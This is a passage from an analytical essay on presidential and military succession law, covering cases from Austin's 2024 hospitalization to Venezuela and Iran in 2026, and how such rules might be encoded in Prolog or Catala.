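Some of the secretary of defense's duties, including air and missile defence of the United States, require him to be within reach of a secure telephone at all times. An ambulance took Lloyd Austin, Biden's secretary of defense, to hospital on the evening of 1 January 2024. The White House did not find out until the afternoon of 4 January.

Under 10 U.S.C. 132(b), the deputy secretary of defense "shall act for" the secretary when the secretary dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to perform his duties. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) calls this provision self-executing, meaning that once the secretary is unable to serve, the deputy becomes acting secretary without anyone declaring it. A rule that needs no declaration seems ideal for an automated system, but it also leaves no one responsible for noticing that the secretary is unable to serve.

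Austin had surgery for prostate cancer under general anaesthetic on 22 December. He told a bodyguard and a junior military assistant that he was having a medical procedure, but told his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, only that he was taking the day off. His office sent her a "transfer of authorities", a routine step when a secretary was out of contact. Staff thought it covered only certain operational powers. Legally, Hicks became acting secretary with all of Austin's powers, but neither she nor her chief of staff knew it.

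On 1 January complications from the surgery left Austin in severe pain. His bodyguard recalled him saying "we're not notifying anybody" and asking for an ambulance without lights or sirens. Austin denied giving either instruction. The inspector general's staff found the bodyguard's account better supported, partly because the bodyguard had asked the emergency operator for a quiet ambulance within minutes of Austin's call.

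Doctors moved Austin to intensive care early the next afternoon. His junior assistant consulted a physician, who advised transferring Austin's authority because he was unlikely to be able to give full attention to any military emergency. Hicks was on holiday in Puerto Rico with secure communications. At 2:16 she received a text message about the transfer of authority. She was not told the reason, and she agreed two minutes later.

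It is unclear who decided on this transfer. Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, Austin's senior military assistant, first told investigators, "I made the decision". In a second interview he said it was less a decision than a "trigger", because nobody could get a secure telephone to the secretary. Austin told Congress the transfer had nothing to do with his physical condition.

| Period | Austin's situation | Hicks's position in law | What Hicks knew |
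|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 December | Surgery and recovery | Acting secretary | He had taken a day off and passed her some powers |
| 1 January to early afternoon on 2 January | In hospital, keeping his powers | Deputy, unless he was already unable | Nothing |
| 2–4 January | Intensive care | Acting secretary | She had some of his powers |
| 4–5 January | Still in hospital | Acting secretary | He was in hospital |
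| 6 and 8 January | Procedures under moderate sedation | Deputy, unless sedation made him unable | Nothing about the procedures |

A White House rule also required departments to telephone its Situation Room "within several minutes" of a cabinet member's incapacitation, but did not define incapacitation. Austin's junior assistant assumed that the White House already knew, because members of its medical unit worked at the hospital. Austin's chief of staff, who was ill at home, spent two days trying to learn more before she told Hicks's office and the White House. Christine Wormuth, the secretary of the army, did not learn during those days that she was next in line if anything happened to Hicks.

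Austin took back his powers at 7 p.m. on 5 January without consulting his doctors, because he felt "able to function". The consent forms for his two later procedures included a warning not to do anything requiring unimpaired mental ability in the 24 hours afterwards. The investigators found no sign that anyone had considered transferring his powers again, and thought someone should have considered it.

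A program applying the statute literally would have needed information about Austin's medical condition, which privacy law stopped the hospital from disclosing even to his staff. A program relying on the Pentagon's email notices would have accepted Hicks's orders only on the subjects they listed, although she held all of Austin's powers. Either program could have kept accepting Austin's orders while he was in intensive care.

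The department changed its procedures within days. From 8 January 2024, notices of a transfer had to give a reason and go to the White House, and a memorandum of 12 January stated that the deputy becomes acting secretary. A directive of 28 May 2024 required bodyguards and assistants to report hospital admissions and losses of secure communication. Under the directive, if the secretary cannot start the transfer in an emergency, the deputy or the next available successor confirms the secretary's inability after consulting the department's general counsel. If anyone questions an official's ability to serve, the acting secretary or next successor advises the president.

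Inspector General Robert Storch found no harm to operations but said that the risks to national defence "were increased unnecessarily", according to the Association of Defense Communities' *IG Releases Review of Austin Hospitalization* (2025). He made twenty recommendations, and Austin accepted all of them. Storch recommended that the department define "medically incapacitated", consider whether an ambulance journey or certain drugs should automatically prompt a review, and consider requiring a medical assessment before a secretary returns. Automatic prompts would give software definite events to detect, but someone would still have to decide whether a secretary in an ambulance with a broken ankle, for example, was unable to do his job.

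### Seoul, December 2024 to March 2025

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and lifted it about six hours later, after the National Assembly voted against it. Prosecutors began investigating him for insurrection. According to The Korea Times (2024), the defence ministry confirmed on 9 December that he still legally controlled the armed forces. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him until the Constitutional Court could rule, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president.

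The court had only six of its nine justices, and removing a president takes six votes, so one justice could have kept Yoon in office by voting against removal. Won (2025), in *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*, recounts that Han refused to fill the empty seats until the two main parties agreed on the candidates. The next day, 27 December, the opposition majority impeached Han as well, with 192 votes out of a possible 300.

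The South Korean constitution requires 200 votes to impeach a president and 151 to impeach a prime minister, but gives no number for a prime minister who is acting as president. The Assembly's Speaker, Woo Won-sik, decided that 151 was enough. Members of Yoon's party shouted for Woo to resign and walked out as the count began (The Korea Times, 2025).

If Woo was right, command of the armed forces had passed from Han to the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok; otherwise Han still held it. A program could have counted the 192 votes correctly and still been unable to determine whose orders were valid. The country avoided having two commanders because Han stepped aside without waiting for a ruling.

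On 24 March 2025, six of the court's eight sitting justices held that 151 votes were enough to impeach Han, as Kwak (2025) reports in *How did Prime Minister Han Duck-soo get reinstated?*. *Acting President's Impeachment Based on 'Prime Minister' Standard*, in The Asia Business Daily, explains their reasoning. They held that the higher threshold protects a president because the people elected him directly, and nobody had elected Han. They also held that acting as president is one of the prime minister's duties, not a separate office.

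The two dissenting justices, Cheong Hyung-sik and Cho Han-chang, considered an acting president's position equivalent to a president's. In their view, an acting president is there to keep the state working in an emergency, which suggests that removing him should be as hard as removing a president. This concern is reasonable, especially when an assembly can suspend one acting president after another by simple majority. But the majority's argument fits the constitution's wording better, because the text treats the prime minister's role as temporary substitution, not succession.

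Cho's position called into question his own appointment to the court, which Choi had made on 31 December. If impeaching Han required 200 votes, it was doubtful whether Choi had ever been acting president and so whether he could appoint anyone.

Han won his case anyway, with five justices rejecting the impeachment on its merits and only one voting to remove him. He resumed command 87 days after losing it. On 10 April the court dismissed a complaint from 108 members of Yoon's party about the Speaker's conduct. It found that the threshold had no settled interpretation when Woo chose 151, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling on Opposition's 'Korea Impeachment Quorum' Jurisdiction Dispute, 6 to 2 'Dismissed'*. The same two justices dissented because Woo had not let members debate the number before they voted.

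A programmer can now write a rule that treats an acting president as the president for command of the forces and as the prime minister for impeachment. Nobody could have written it with confidence on 27 December, when a force would have needed it. South Korea changed its commander twice more. After the court removed Yoon, Han resigned on 1 May to run for president. Choi resigned that night, which left the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, in charge until the election winner took office on 4 June. Neither change raised a similar dispute, because resignations and election results leave a clear record.

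### The calls of 2026

For much of 2026, critics of Trump asked Vance and the cabinet to use Section 4 against him. *Calls Grow To Remove Trump From Office Using the 25th Amendment* (Levine, 2026) reports that the April calls followed what it describes as a threat of genocide against Iran, and that some came from prominent right-wing commentators. A profane post about Iran revived the calls by June. *Trump Faces Calls for the 25th Amendment Over Public Tantrum* (Ornedo, 2026) reports another round in October after a public outburst.

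On 12 November Trump posted eight times in six hours. He announced that the country did not need a deal with Iran and that Vance, who had been leading the talks, would concentrate on corruption in Democratic states instead. *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment After Morning Meltdown* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that the calls to use the amendment came mostly from users of the social network X, along with the journalist Ray Locker. Later that month the psychologist Vincent Greenwood, citing his own assessment of Trump, urged Vance to act, according to Raw Story's *Longtime Trump-watching psychologist makes dark warning* (2026).

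The White House rejects all of this. Its spokesman Davis Ingle told the Daily Beast that Trump "remains in excellent health", praised his sharpness and energy, and accused the publication of pushing baseless conspiracy theories. He contrasted Trump with Biden, saying Democrats and the press had covered up Biden's decline.

Trump's defenders can also draw on Pence's argument from 2021, since most of the calls object to what Trump has said or threatened. His critics can answer that a threat of mass killing is closer to Kalt's case of a president about to do something catastrophic. Greenwood's appeal is based instead on Trump's mental condition, but the amendment gives outside psychologists no part in the decision.

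By early December 2026 Vance and the department heads had sent no declaration. An automated force applying the amendment literally would therefore still treat Trump as commander in chief, however many people called for his removal. *Clinical psychologist begs JD Vance to invoke the 25th Amendment against Trump* (Galenti, 2026) reports that Democrats are preparing legislation on the president's ability to serve. A panel like the one in Raskin's bills would face the same obstacles as before, because Trump could veto the bill creating it and the panel would need Vance's agreement to act.

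## Venezuela and Iran in 2026: a captured president and a killed supreme leader

Bayh's example of a captured president has never occurred in the United States, but it occurred in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, when American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Everyone agreed that he could not govern from there, but they disagreed about what kind of absence this was under Venezuelan law, and so about how long his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, could command in his place.

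### Two kinds of absence

Venezuela's 1999 constitution covers a president's permanent and temporary absences in separate articles. Article 233 lists the causes of a permanent absence: death, resignation, removal by the Supreme Tribunal of Justice (the country's highest court), permanent incapacity, abandonment of office and recall by the voters. A medical board chosen by the Tribunal must certify permanent incapacity, with the National Assembly's approval, and the Assembly declares whether a president has abandoned the office.

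Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* explains that if a permanent absence begins in the first four years of the six-year term, the vice president takes over and the country elects a new president within 30 days. If it begins in the last two years, the vice president serves out the term. Maduro was about a year into his term when he was captured.

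Article 234 covers temporary absences. *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* (Hernández, 2026) gives foreign travel as an example and notes that the vice president steps in without any formality. The vice president can serve for 90 days, and the Assembly can add another 90. If the absence lasts more than 90 days, the Assembly can also vote to treat it as permanent, which leads to an election.

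| | Permanent absence (Article 233) | Temporary absence (Article 234) | "Forced absence" (ruling of 3 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the listed causes | The president cannot exercise his powers for now | Foreign forces have seized the president |
| Certifier | The Tribunal, the Assembly or the voters, depending on the cause | None at the start; the Assembly after 90 days | The Tribunal, on its own initiative |
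| Who takes over | The vice president, in Maduro's case | The vice president | The vice president |
| Time limit | Election within 30 days | 90 days, plus 90 if the Assembly agrees | None |

An automated force would have obeyed Rodríguez on the first day under any of the three columns. The choice between them mattered only later.

### The Tribunal's ruling

The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026) ruled on the day of the raid, although nobody had brought a case. Its Constitutional Chamber described the seizure as an exceptional event that the constitution did not literally foresee. It found signs of the general kind of impossibility that Article 234 covers, and noted that under Article 239 the vice president fills the president's temporary absences. As an urgent precaution, it ordered Rodríguez to take on all the president's powers as acting president and had the order sent to the military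 high command.

The judges used the successor specified in Article 234 but did not apply the article's 90-day limit. They expressly declined to decide whether the absence was temporary or permanent, and left that to other bodies in later proceedings.

The ruling had some merit, because foreign forces had just attacked the capital and the high command needed to know within hours whom to obey. No American statute provides for a court or anyone else to send the armed forces such a notice. Leaving the classification open also respected the Assembly's role, at least formally.

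But if a vice president takes over during a temporary absence without any formality, the armed forces already had a commander. According to Hernández, the order mainly freed Rodríguez from the limits that came with the job, because a permanent absence would have triggered an election that threatened the regime. He points out that in January 2013, when President Hugo Chávez was ill in Cuba, the same chamber let Maduro, then vice president, run the country without declaring any absence. It justified that decision by "administrative continuity", a phrase it used again in the 2026 ruling.

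The critics disagree about what the Tribunal should have done instead. Hernández thinks the absence was at least temporary, but sees little sense in waiting 180 days for a man facing trial in New York. He thinks the Assembly should have declared that Maduro had abandoned his office. "Abandoned" is an awkward term for a president whom soldiers took by force. Caracas Chronicles avoids this problem by reading the list in Article 233 as examples, so that imprisonment abroad could also count as a permanent absence.

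The government reads the list in Article 233 as complete. According to Infobae's *Delcy Rodríguez cumple el plazo máximo de la Presidencia encargada* (2026), it argues that the constitution does not provide for an event like the one on 3 January, and it refuses to accept that Maduro will not return. This is a reasonable argument against applying Article 233, since the list does not include capture. But it does not rule out Article 234, which has no list. If Maduro's absence was not permanent, it was temporary, and the 90-day limit applied.

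A more radical objection is that Maduro was not the lawful president. Roberto Abdul, an opposition activist, told Latin America Reports' *Delcy Rodríguez’s term as acting president has expired* (2026) that the opposition had produced nearly 83 per cent of the tally sheets from the 2024 election, and that they showed its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. Hernández concludes that the electoral council should declare González president. Rodríguez would then have had no presidency to take over, because she owed her own post to Maduro.

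Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, asked how the opposition could demand a declaration that Maduro was permanently absent when it had always said that he never won. This was a debating point, but a programmer would face the same problem, because Articles 233 and 234 start from a sitting president. A program that started with Maduro as president would return Rodríguez, while one that started with González would not register an absence.

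### Ninety days, then 180

The first 90 days ended on 3 April according to Caracas Chronicles, which counts from the ruling, or on 5 April according to Latin America Reports. The Assembly, which government loyalists control, was due to debate the matter between 6 and 10 April but had not done so by 24 April. Its president, Jorge Rodríguez, who is the acting president's brother, told the Spanish newspaper El País that the economy was the most important thing for now and that he could not say when the first election would take place, or even what it would be for.

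News agencies reported in early July that Rodríguez's 180-day interim mandate was expiring, although the Assembly had not voted for the second 90 days. MercoPress's *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that it was unclear what would come next. Several trade unions called protests against what they considered a "usurpation" of power. The legal group Acceso a la Justicia told Infobae that Venezuela was entering a period of open and unprecedented unconstitutionality, and that the Assembly had failed in its duties by letting the whole period expire without a debate.

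Rodríguez carried on. Much of the country's attention was on the two earthquakes of 24 June, which had killed more than 2,500 people by the official count.

Legal interpretations differ on whom an automated force should have obeyed after the time limit expired. Caracas Chronicles maintains that an absence must count as permanent at that point. On that reading, an election was overdue, but Rodríguez kept command because the vice president serves until a new president takes office. A stricter reader could argue that Article 234 gives the decision to the Assembly, which had not voted. The absence would then still be temporary, nobody would have had authority to fill it, and a program would have fallen back on the president, who was in a Brooklyn jail. Under the January ruling, which has no expiry date, Rodríguez stayed in command indefinitely.

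The armed forces acted on the last of these. On 29 January Rodríguez received the baton of command and the insignia of the armed forces, according to INE's *RESUMEN NOTAS ENERO 2026* (2026), a digest of official news. She later had enough authority to move Vladimir Padrino López, defence minister for eleven years, to the agriculture ministry.

Sources disagree even on whether the 30-day limit applies to calling an election or holding it. Hernández writes that elections must be "called" within 30 days, while Caracas Chronicles writes that they must be "held" by then. Venezuelans voted for Chávez's successor on 14 April 2013, 40 days after officials announced his death on 5 March. Infobae's *El chavismo dejó de identificar a Delcy Rodríguez como “encargada”* (2026) cites that election as an example of the rule working properly, but a program that required elections to be held within 30 days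 would have marked it as late.

An automated force would also have had to determine which rulings existed. Hernández noted on 5 January that the ruling had appeared only on the government's social media. Caracas Chronicles suspects a second ruling, because the Official Gazette of 14 January announced one on the legal framework for the forced absence that was not on the Tribunal's website. This may read too much into the notice, whose wording closely follows the first paragraph of the order of 3 January. A force that accepted only officially published law would have had to ignore the first ruling in its first days and rely on the 90-day period in Article 234.

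During the summer the official media stopped putting "(e)", short for *encargada* ("acting"), after Rodríguez's title. No court or assembly had changed her status, but software that looked up titles would have recorded a promotion. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that in late October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority, again without a date. She ruled out holding them soon, and the headline of Europa Press' *Rodríguez descarta convocar elecciones a corto plazo* (2026) quotes her as saying that a date does not measure the political horizon.

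The category was the first part of the Venezuelan rule to fail. Everyone knew the president had been captured, but the constitution had no agreed name for this, and the Tribunal supplied one without a time limit. The Assembly, as certifier, failed next. It could have restarted the clock on any day after 3 April by voting either way, and not voting kept Rodríguez in power as effectively as a vote would have. A time limit that depends on a vote works only if the vote is held, so a programmer would have to specify what happens if it isn't.

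### Tehran, 28 February

Eight weeks after the raid on Caracas, the United States and Israel began a war on Iran by bombing the Tehran compound of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, killing him. *After Khamenei* (Vatanka, 2026) describes him as the authority behind every major decision on war and peace for nearly four decades. The first day's attacks also killed the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful force that operates alongside the regular army.

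For some hours Iranian officials said that Khamenei was alive. They may have been hiding his death or unaware of it. During that time, an automated force applying the constitution literally would have kept treating him as its commander, since it could hardly have relied on the attackers' claim that he was dead. It would have been waiting for orders he could not give in the opening hours of a war, when orders mattered most.

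Once officials had confirmed the supreme leader's death, Article 111 of Iran's constitution made clear who would take over his duties: a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets legislation. The three serve until the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses a new leader, which it must do as soon as possible. For some decisions, including declaring war or peace and appointing the top commanders, they need the approval of three-quarters of the Expediency Council, which advises the leader.

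That last condition could have been a serious obstacle with three of the top military posts suddenly empty, but Khamenei had prepared for it. Six days before the strike, Euronews' *Larijani takes over Iran's preparations for war, says report* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that he had named four layers of replacements for senior posts. He had also reportedly made Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, responsible for managing the war and for the survival of the political system.

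A list of named replacements is about as close as a succession rule gets to a program. The software goes down the list until it finds someone alive. But it has to know who is dead, and units that have lost contact with headquarters may disagree about that. One could be taking orders from the second person on the list while another, which has received word of a later strike, has moved on to the third. The list was also drawn up by a leader who was now dead, and Article 111 gives the council and the Expediency Council the power to appoint top commanders. People were unlikely to insist on that procedure in wartime, but a program that applied the article literally might have required it.

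Larijani's position was harder to reconcile with the constitution because he was not one of the three council members. DW's *Who is Ali Larijani, the unofficial strongman in Iran?* (2026) reported on 3 March that he seemed to be in charge, and a later profile, *Ali Larijani*, describes him as the country's de facto leader after Khamenei's death. If he had given the armed forces an order then, a program applying Article 111 would have rejected it, while officers who knew what Khamenei had asked him to do would probably have obeyed. An air strike killed him on 17 March.

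### A leader out of sight

By 9 March the Assembly of Experts had chosen Khamenei's second-eldest son, Mojtaba, as supreme leader. Ahram Online's *This is not our war. This is not our choice* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told PBS the same day that the appointment showed American and Israeli hopes for regime change had failed.

Phenomenal World's *War and Succession* (2026) examines how the son of a supreme leader came to succeed him in a republic that had overthrown a monarchy. The elder Khamenei had reportedly left a will opposing hereditary succession, but this made no legal difference because Article 107 leaves the choice to the Assembly of Experts. Article 109 requires a leader to have religious learning, a sense of justice, political judgment and courage. Like "unable", these are standards, and a machine could not have checked whether the son met them, although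 it could have checked that the Assembly had announced a name.

Death is the clearest category in any succession law, and in Iran certification and timing also worked. The Assembly of Experts, meeting under bombardment and with no fixed deadline, chose a leader in a little over a week. The failure was in establishing the fact of Khamenei's death, because for hours officials said that he was alive.

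The condition of his son, Mojtaba, is less certain. The strike that killed the father disfigured Mojtaba, according to DW, and in July he was absent even from the official mourning ceremonies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported doubts about his recovery at about the same time, although it described the new leadership as more entrenched than the old. Article 111 also allows the council of three to stand in for a leader who is temporarily ill, and the Assembly of Experts to dismiss one who is no longer capable. Until the council steps in or the Assembly dismisses him, the armed forces have to accept any order that reaches them in Mojtaba's name.

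### General instructions

Iran's forces fired missiles and drones across the Middle East from the first day, without waiting for any of this. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* traces the doctrine they followed to the mid-2000s. After watching the American invasion of Iraq, Iranian planners wanted forces that could keep fighting if an enemy destroyed the leadership in Tehran. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the IRGC from 2007 to 2019, divided its command into 31 cells, each able to operate if the others were gone.

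On Sunday 1 March, drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reports that one struck a building where foreign workers lived, injuring one of them, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an odd target because it had been mediating talks between Iran and the United States. Araghchi told Al Jazeera the same day that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026) reports that he also described the military units as "independent and somewhat isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given in advance.

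This was predelegation, but with conventional weapons and on a much larger scale than anything Eisenhower had signed. Unlike the American and Soviet arrangements, it was actually used, so it offers some evidence of how such orders work after the leader dies.

The argument for giving forces their orders in advance is that Iran lost its supreme leader and much of its high command in a day, and its forces went on fighting. The National reports that the scale of Iran's response surprised many people. Araghchi said, "Bombings in our capital have no impact on our ability to conduct war." If every unit had needed a fresh order, some would have been waiting for Khamenei while officials insisted that he was alive, and others for a council that had only just been formed.

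Standing orders are supposed to deter an attack on the leader, but Iran's did not, even though state media had described the doctrine. The United States and Israel killed Khamenei, perhaps because they did not believe the doctrine would work or thought his death was worth the retaliation.

### "Not our choice"

Araghchi's remark about Oman suggests a less favourable reading, that the instructions had taken the choice of targets away from political leaders. President Masoud Pezeshkian, a member of the council of three, gave this reading some support when he apologised to Iran's neighbours on 7 March. According to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, he suggested that units had attacked under "fire at will" instructions after the first strikes killed their commanders. MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026) reports that he attributed the launches to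 the chaos that followed those deaths.

Both men had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. Iran was hitting countries that it would have to live with after the war, and Araghchi had been speaking by phone with the foreign ministers of Oman and Qatar. Blaming isolated units let him express regret and disclaim responsibility without promising that the attacks would stop. His other remarks that weekend are hard to reconcile with that explanation. He said that he had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which means that he could reach at least some of them. He also boasted that the mosaic defence "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end", which implies more control over the forces than a government would have if it could not keep them from bombing its own mediator.

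Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* goes further and dismisses the claim of lost control as political rhetoric. The Forum, an American think tank that campaigns against the Iranian government, points out that Iran struck Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. It argues that confused units would have fired sporadically, and that Tehran had repeatedly threatened before the war to make any conflict regional.

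This is good evidence that somebody had planned the strikes on the Gulf states, but not that anyone was still in charge of them. If Khamenei or his generals had approved a list of targets in January, the units that fired on 28 February were following orders from people who were now dead. The surviving politicians could then truthfully say that they had not chosen the targets, even though the Iranian state had chosen them. The attack on Oman is the strongest evidence of a real loss of control, because it is hard to see what the survivors gained from it. But a planner thinking about American supply lines might have put a large Omani port on the list months earlier, before anyone knew how much Iran would need a mediator.

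The second reading follows from the first. Because the instructions did not depend on anyone in Tehran, they kept the forces fighting, but they were also hard for anyone in Tehran to change. How much control the politicians lost is uncertain. It was probably less than Araghchi implied, though evidence from the following week suggests they did lose some.

An automated force would have followed such a list at least as faithfully as the IRGC did. It would not have taken Oman's importance to the negotiations into account unless somebody had written that into its instructions. An officer might have known and held back, but if people did choose the target at Duqm, they evidently did not hold back. Iran's allies used their discretion in very different ways. A source close to Hezbollah told The National that pro-Iranian groups had no central command room, only a "shared understanding" of the risks.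 By 5 March Hezbollah was in a full-scale war with Israel, while the Houthis in Yemen had stayed out.

### The order to stop

On 6 March the interim council tried to narrow the instructions, much as Johnson had narrowed Furtherance in 1968, though Iran was already at war. It decided that the armed forces should not attack neighbouring countries or fire missiles at them unless an attack on Iran came from those countries' territory. Pezeshkian said in a speech translated by Atlas News that the council had passed this decision on to the forces.

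Missiles and drones were still flying towards Gulf Arab states when President Pezeshkian apologised the next day. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) took this as a sign that the political leadership did not have full command of the armed forces. The order may not yet have reached every unit, as one would expect if they were as isolated as Araghchi had said, or commanders may have received it and ignored it. *The Islamic Republic 3.0*, a survey of who holds power in Iran, calls Pezeshkian "the powerless president" and reports that others make the final decisions on war.

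The order to halt attacks looks valid under Article 111, which gives the three-member council the leader's duties, including command of the armed forces. A commander who wanted to resist could have argued that halting attacks on a country amounts to making peace with it, which would have required approval from three-quarters of the Expediency Council. He could also have asked for proof that the council had agreed, since Pezeshkian was only one member and Article 111 does not specify how many must agree. Both questions would have had to be settled before a program stopped firing.

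The exception in the order might have kept a unit firing anyway. Several Gulf states host American bases, so a unit under air attack could easily believe that the aircraft had come from one of them. The council did not say who would decide where the aircraft had come from, so a missile crew that had lost contact with Tehran would have had to work that out for itself.

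## 1986 to 2026: writing succession law as a computer program

Iran's interim council ordered its forces not to fire on neighbouring countries unless an attack came from their territory. Even a program for an order this simple would need someone to tell it whether an attack had come from a neighbour's territory. Computer scientists at Imperial College London met the same difficulty in the early 1980s when they wrote a citizenship law as a program.

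### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Under the British Nationality Act 1981, citizenship depends mostly on concrete facts, such as where and when people were born and who their parents are. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. Each rule had one conclusion and a list of conditions. Simplified, the first one looked like this:

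```
X is a British citizen
   IF  X was born in the United Kingdom on date D
   AND D is no earlier than the day the Act took effect
   AND Z is a parent of X
   AND Z was a citizen on date D
```

The group used Prolog, a programming language that works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule that concludes someone is a citizen and treats each of the rule's conditions as a new question. It answers what it can from other rules, stored facts or simple calculations, and prompts the user for the rest.

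In the paper's sample session, the program prompts the user for Peter's date of birth, who his father is and whether Peter died before the date in question. It needs the last answer because a person stops being a citizen at death. The program cannot check the answers, so it accepts what the user types.

The Act also contains vague phrases such as "good character". The group let the program assume that these conditions were met and include the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An immigration adviser can use such an answer, but an automated force could not act on the answer that the vice president is in command if the president is unable to serve.

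The group handled official discretion better. Where the Act let a minister relax a time limit if he saw fit, they wrote one rule for ordinary cases and another with the added condition that the minister had decided to relax the limit. The senators of 1965 treated inability similarly, leaving the word undefined and choosing who would declare it.

COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), a review by a research project on computational law, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle what the Act's vague terms mean, so a user can answer the program's questions sincerely and still be wrong in law. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues in the Imperial group concede in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* that the Act may have been unusually easy because it was fairly short, clear and self-contained. They moved on to British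 welfare law, which filled some 600 pages and came with a clerks' manual of about the same length.

American succession law is shorter than either. Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment and section 19 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code would fit on two or three pages. But several of the disputed points depend on speeches from 1965 and Justice Department opinions, which would be missing from a program based only on those pages.

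### When nobody can show the contrary

The Act has a clause for newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The law treats such a child as born in the country to a parent who was a citizen or had settled there, "unless the contrary is shown". This clause gave the programmers more trouble than the vague phrases did.

Prolog handles "not" through negation as failure. If the program tries every way of proving a statement and fails, it treats the statement as false. This works when the program has all the relevant facts, a condition that logicians call the closed world assumption when it is taken for granted. For example, a program with a complete register of impeachments can conclude that an official missing from the register has not been impeached.

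The method fails for the abandoned infant because the clause contains two negatives. The child is a citizen if nobody has shown that the parents did *not* qualify. If the parents are unknown and the program uses negation as failure for both negatives, it cannot prove that either parent qualified, so it concludes that neither did. It then treats that conclusion as proof and denies citizenship to the children the clause was meant to protect. The group avoided the problem by having the program ask the user directly for the negative fact, and only after the user had identified both parents.

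A programmer who writes a rule about a missing president faces the same choice:

```
Rule 1   The president is alive  IF nobody has shown that he is dead.
Rule 2   The president is dead   IF nobody has shown that he is alive.
```

If no news arrives, the program treats the president as alive under Rule 1 and dead under Rule 2. The results differ only because the programmer required proof of death in the first rule and proof of life in the second, though both rules sound cautious. Rule 1 would have kept Ali Khamenei in command for hours after the strike that killed him, and Rule 2 would have removed Mikhail Gorbachev as soon as the plotters cut his telephone lines at Foros.

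Robert Kowalski, a member of the Imperial group, suggests a remedy in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. A program should infer "not" only where somebody has expressly declared that the list of ways to prove a statement is complete. The Senate could declare its record of confirmations complete, but after an attack on Washington nobody could honestly declare a list of survivors complete. The program would then have to return "unknown" instead of "dead" or "alive". That is more truthful than either rule, but it leaves the force without a commander until somebody finds out who survived.

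Conclusions that rest on missing information may also have to be withdrawn. If the infant's parents are later found and neither qualified, the program must withdraw its finding of citizenship. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act made no provision for this. Although a government can correct a citizenship record years later, a force cannot undo a missile launch ordered by the wrong commander.

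### Catala and law as code

Lawyers usually write the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around that habit. The language uses default logic, in which a conclusion follows from its conditions unless a known fact triggers an exception. Priorities decide between exceptions that apply at once. The programmer writes each piece of code next to the paragraph of law it translates, so a lawyer can compare the two.

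Under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the general rule is that the president commands. A declaration of inability is an exception to that rule, the president's letter of recovery is an exception to the declaration, and a renewed declaration is an exception to the letter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies such chains of exceptions as a pattern on which language models fail, but formal languages handle them well.

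Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits and on an American tax rule about selling a home. Under one part of the tax rule, a surviving spouse gets a larger exemption if certain conditions held immediately before the other spouse died, so the program must check facts from an earlier date. A program for section 19 must do the same to recognise an acting president who has already resigned as Speaker.

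They also report finding a bug in the official software for the family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) instead reports that Catala matched the official simulator and that the rule was missing from OpenFisca, a separate coded model of the law. In both accounts, the Catala translation exposed a rule that an earlier translation of the law had left out.

The designers limit Catala to what they call computational law, such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where the law defines its terms well and seldom calls for human judgement. Even there, someone has to decide how to count a period of "two years". *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) sets out exact rules for these calculations. If adding a month would produce a date that does not exist, the program can round the date up or down, or stop with an error.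 Adding four days to 4 March never causes that problem. But Catala, as its designers described it in 2021, stores a date as a year, a month and a day, which suits tax returns better than disputes over a transfer of command at noon. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends the language with duties and further operators for time.

Governments have taken up the general idea. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began its Better Rules programme in 2018, and Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since the same year. New South Wales published code for its community gaming regulation in 2020, which a compliance tool now uses. The same survey says the French finance administration uses Catala for parts of its tax law. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions only two proofs of concept, one with the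 tax authority and one with the family benefits agency. Catala's software page, OCaml's *package catala*, warns that the compiler is unstable and lacks some features.

*Law And Order* (2026) points out that people still do most of the translation by hand, and proposes a way to automate it for tax forms. The system writes code for each box on a form, runs it on cases with known answers and corrects the mistakes. Tax agencies have plenty of such cases. One translation of French tax law passed all 476 usable tests that the administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Nobody has ever used Section 4, so a programmer would have no real case to test it on.

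### Section 4 in code

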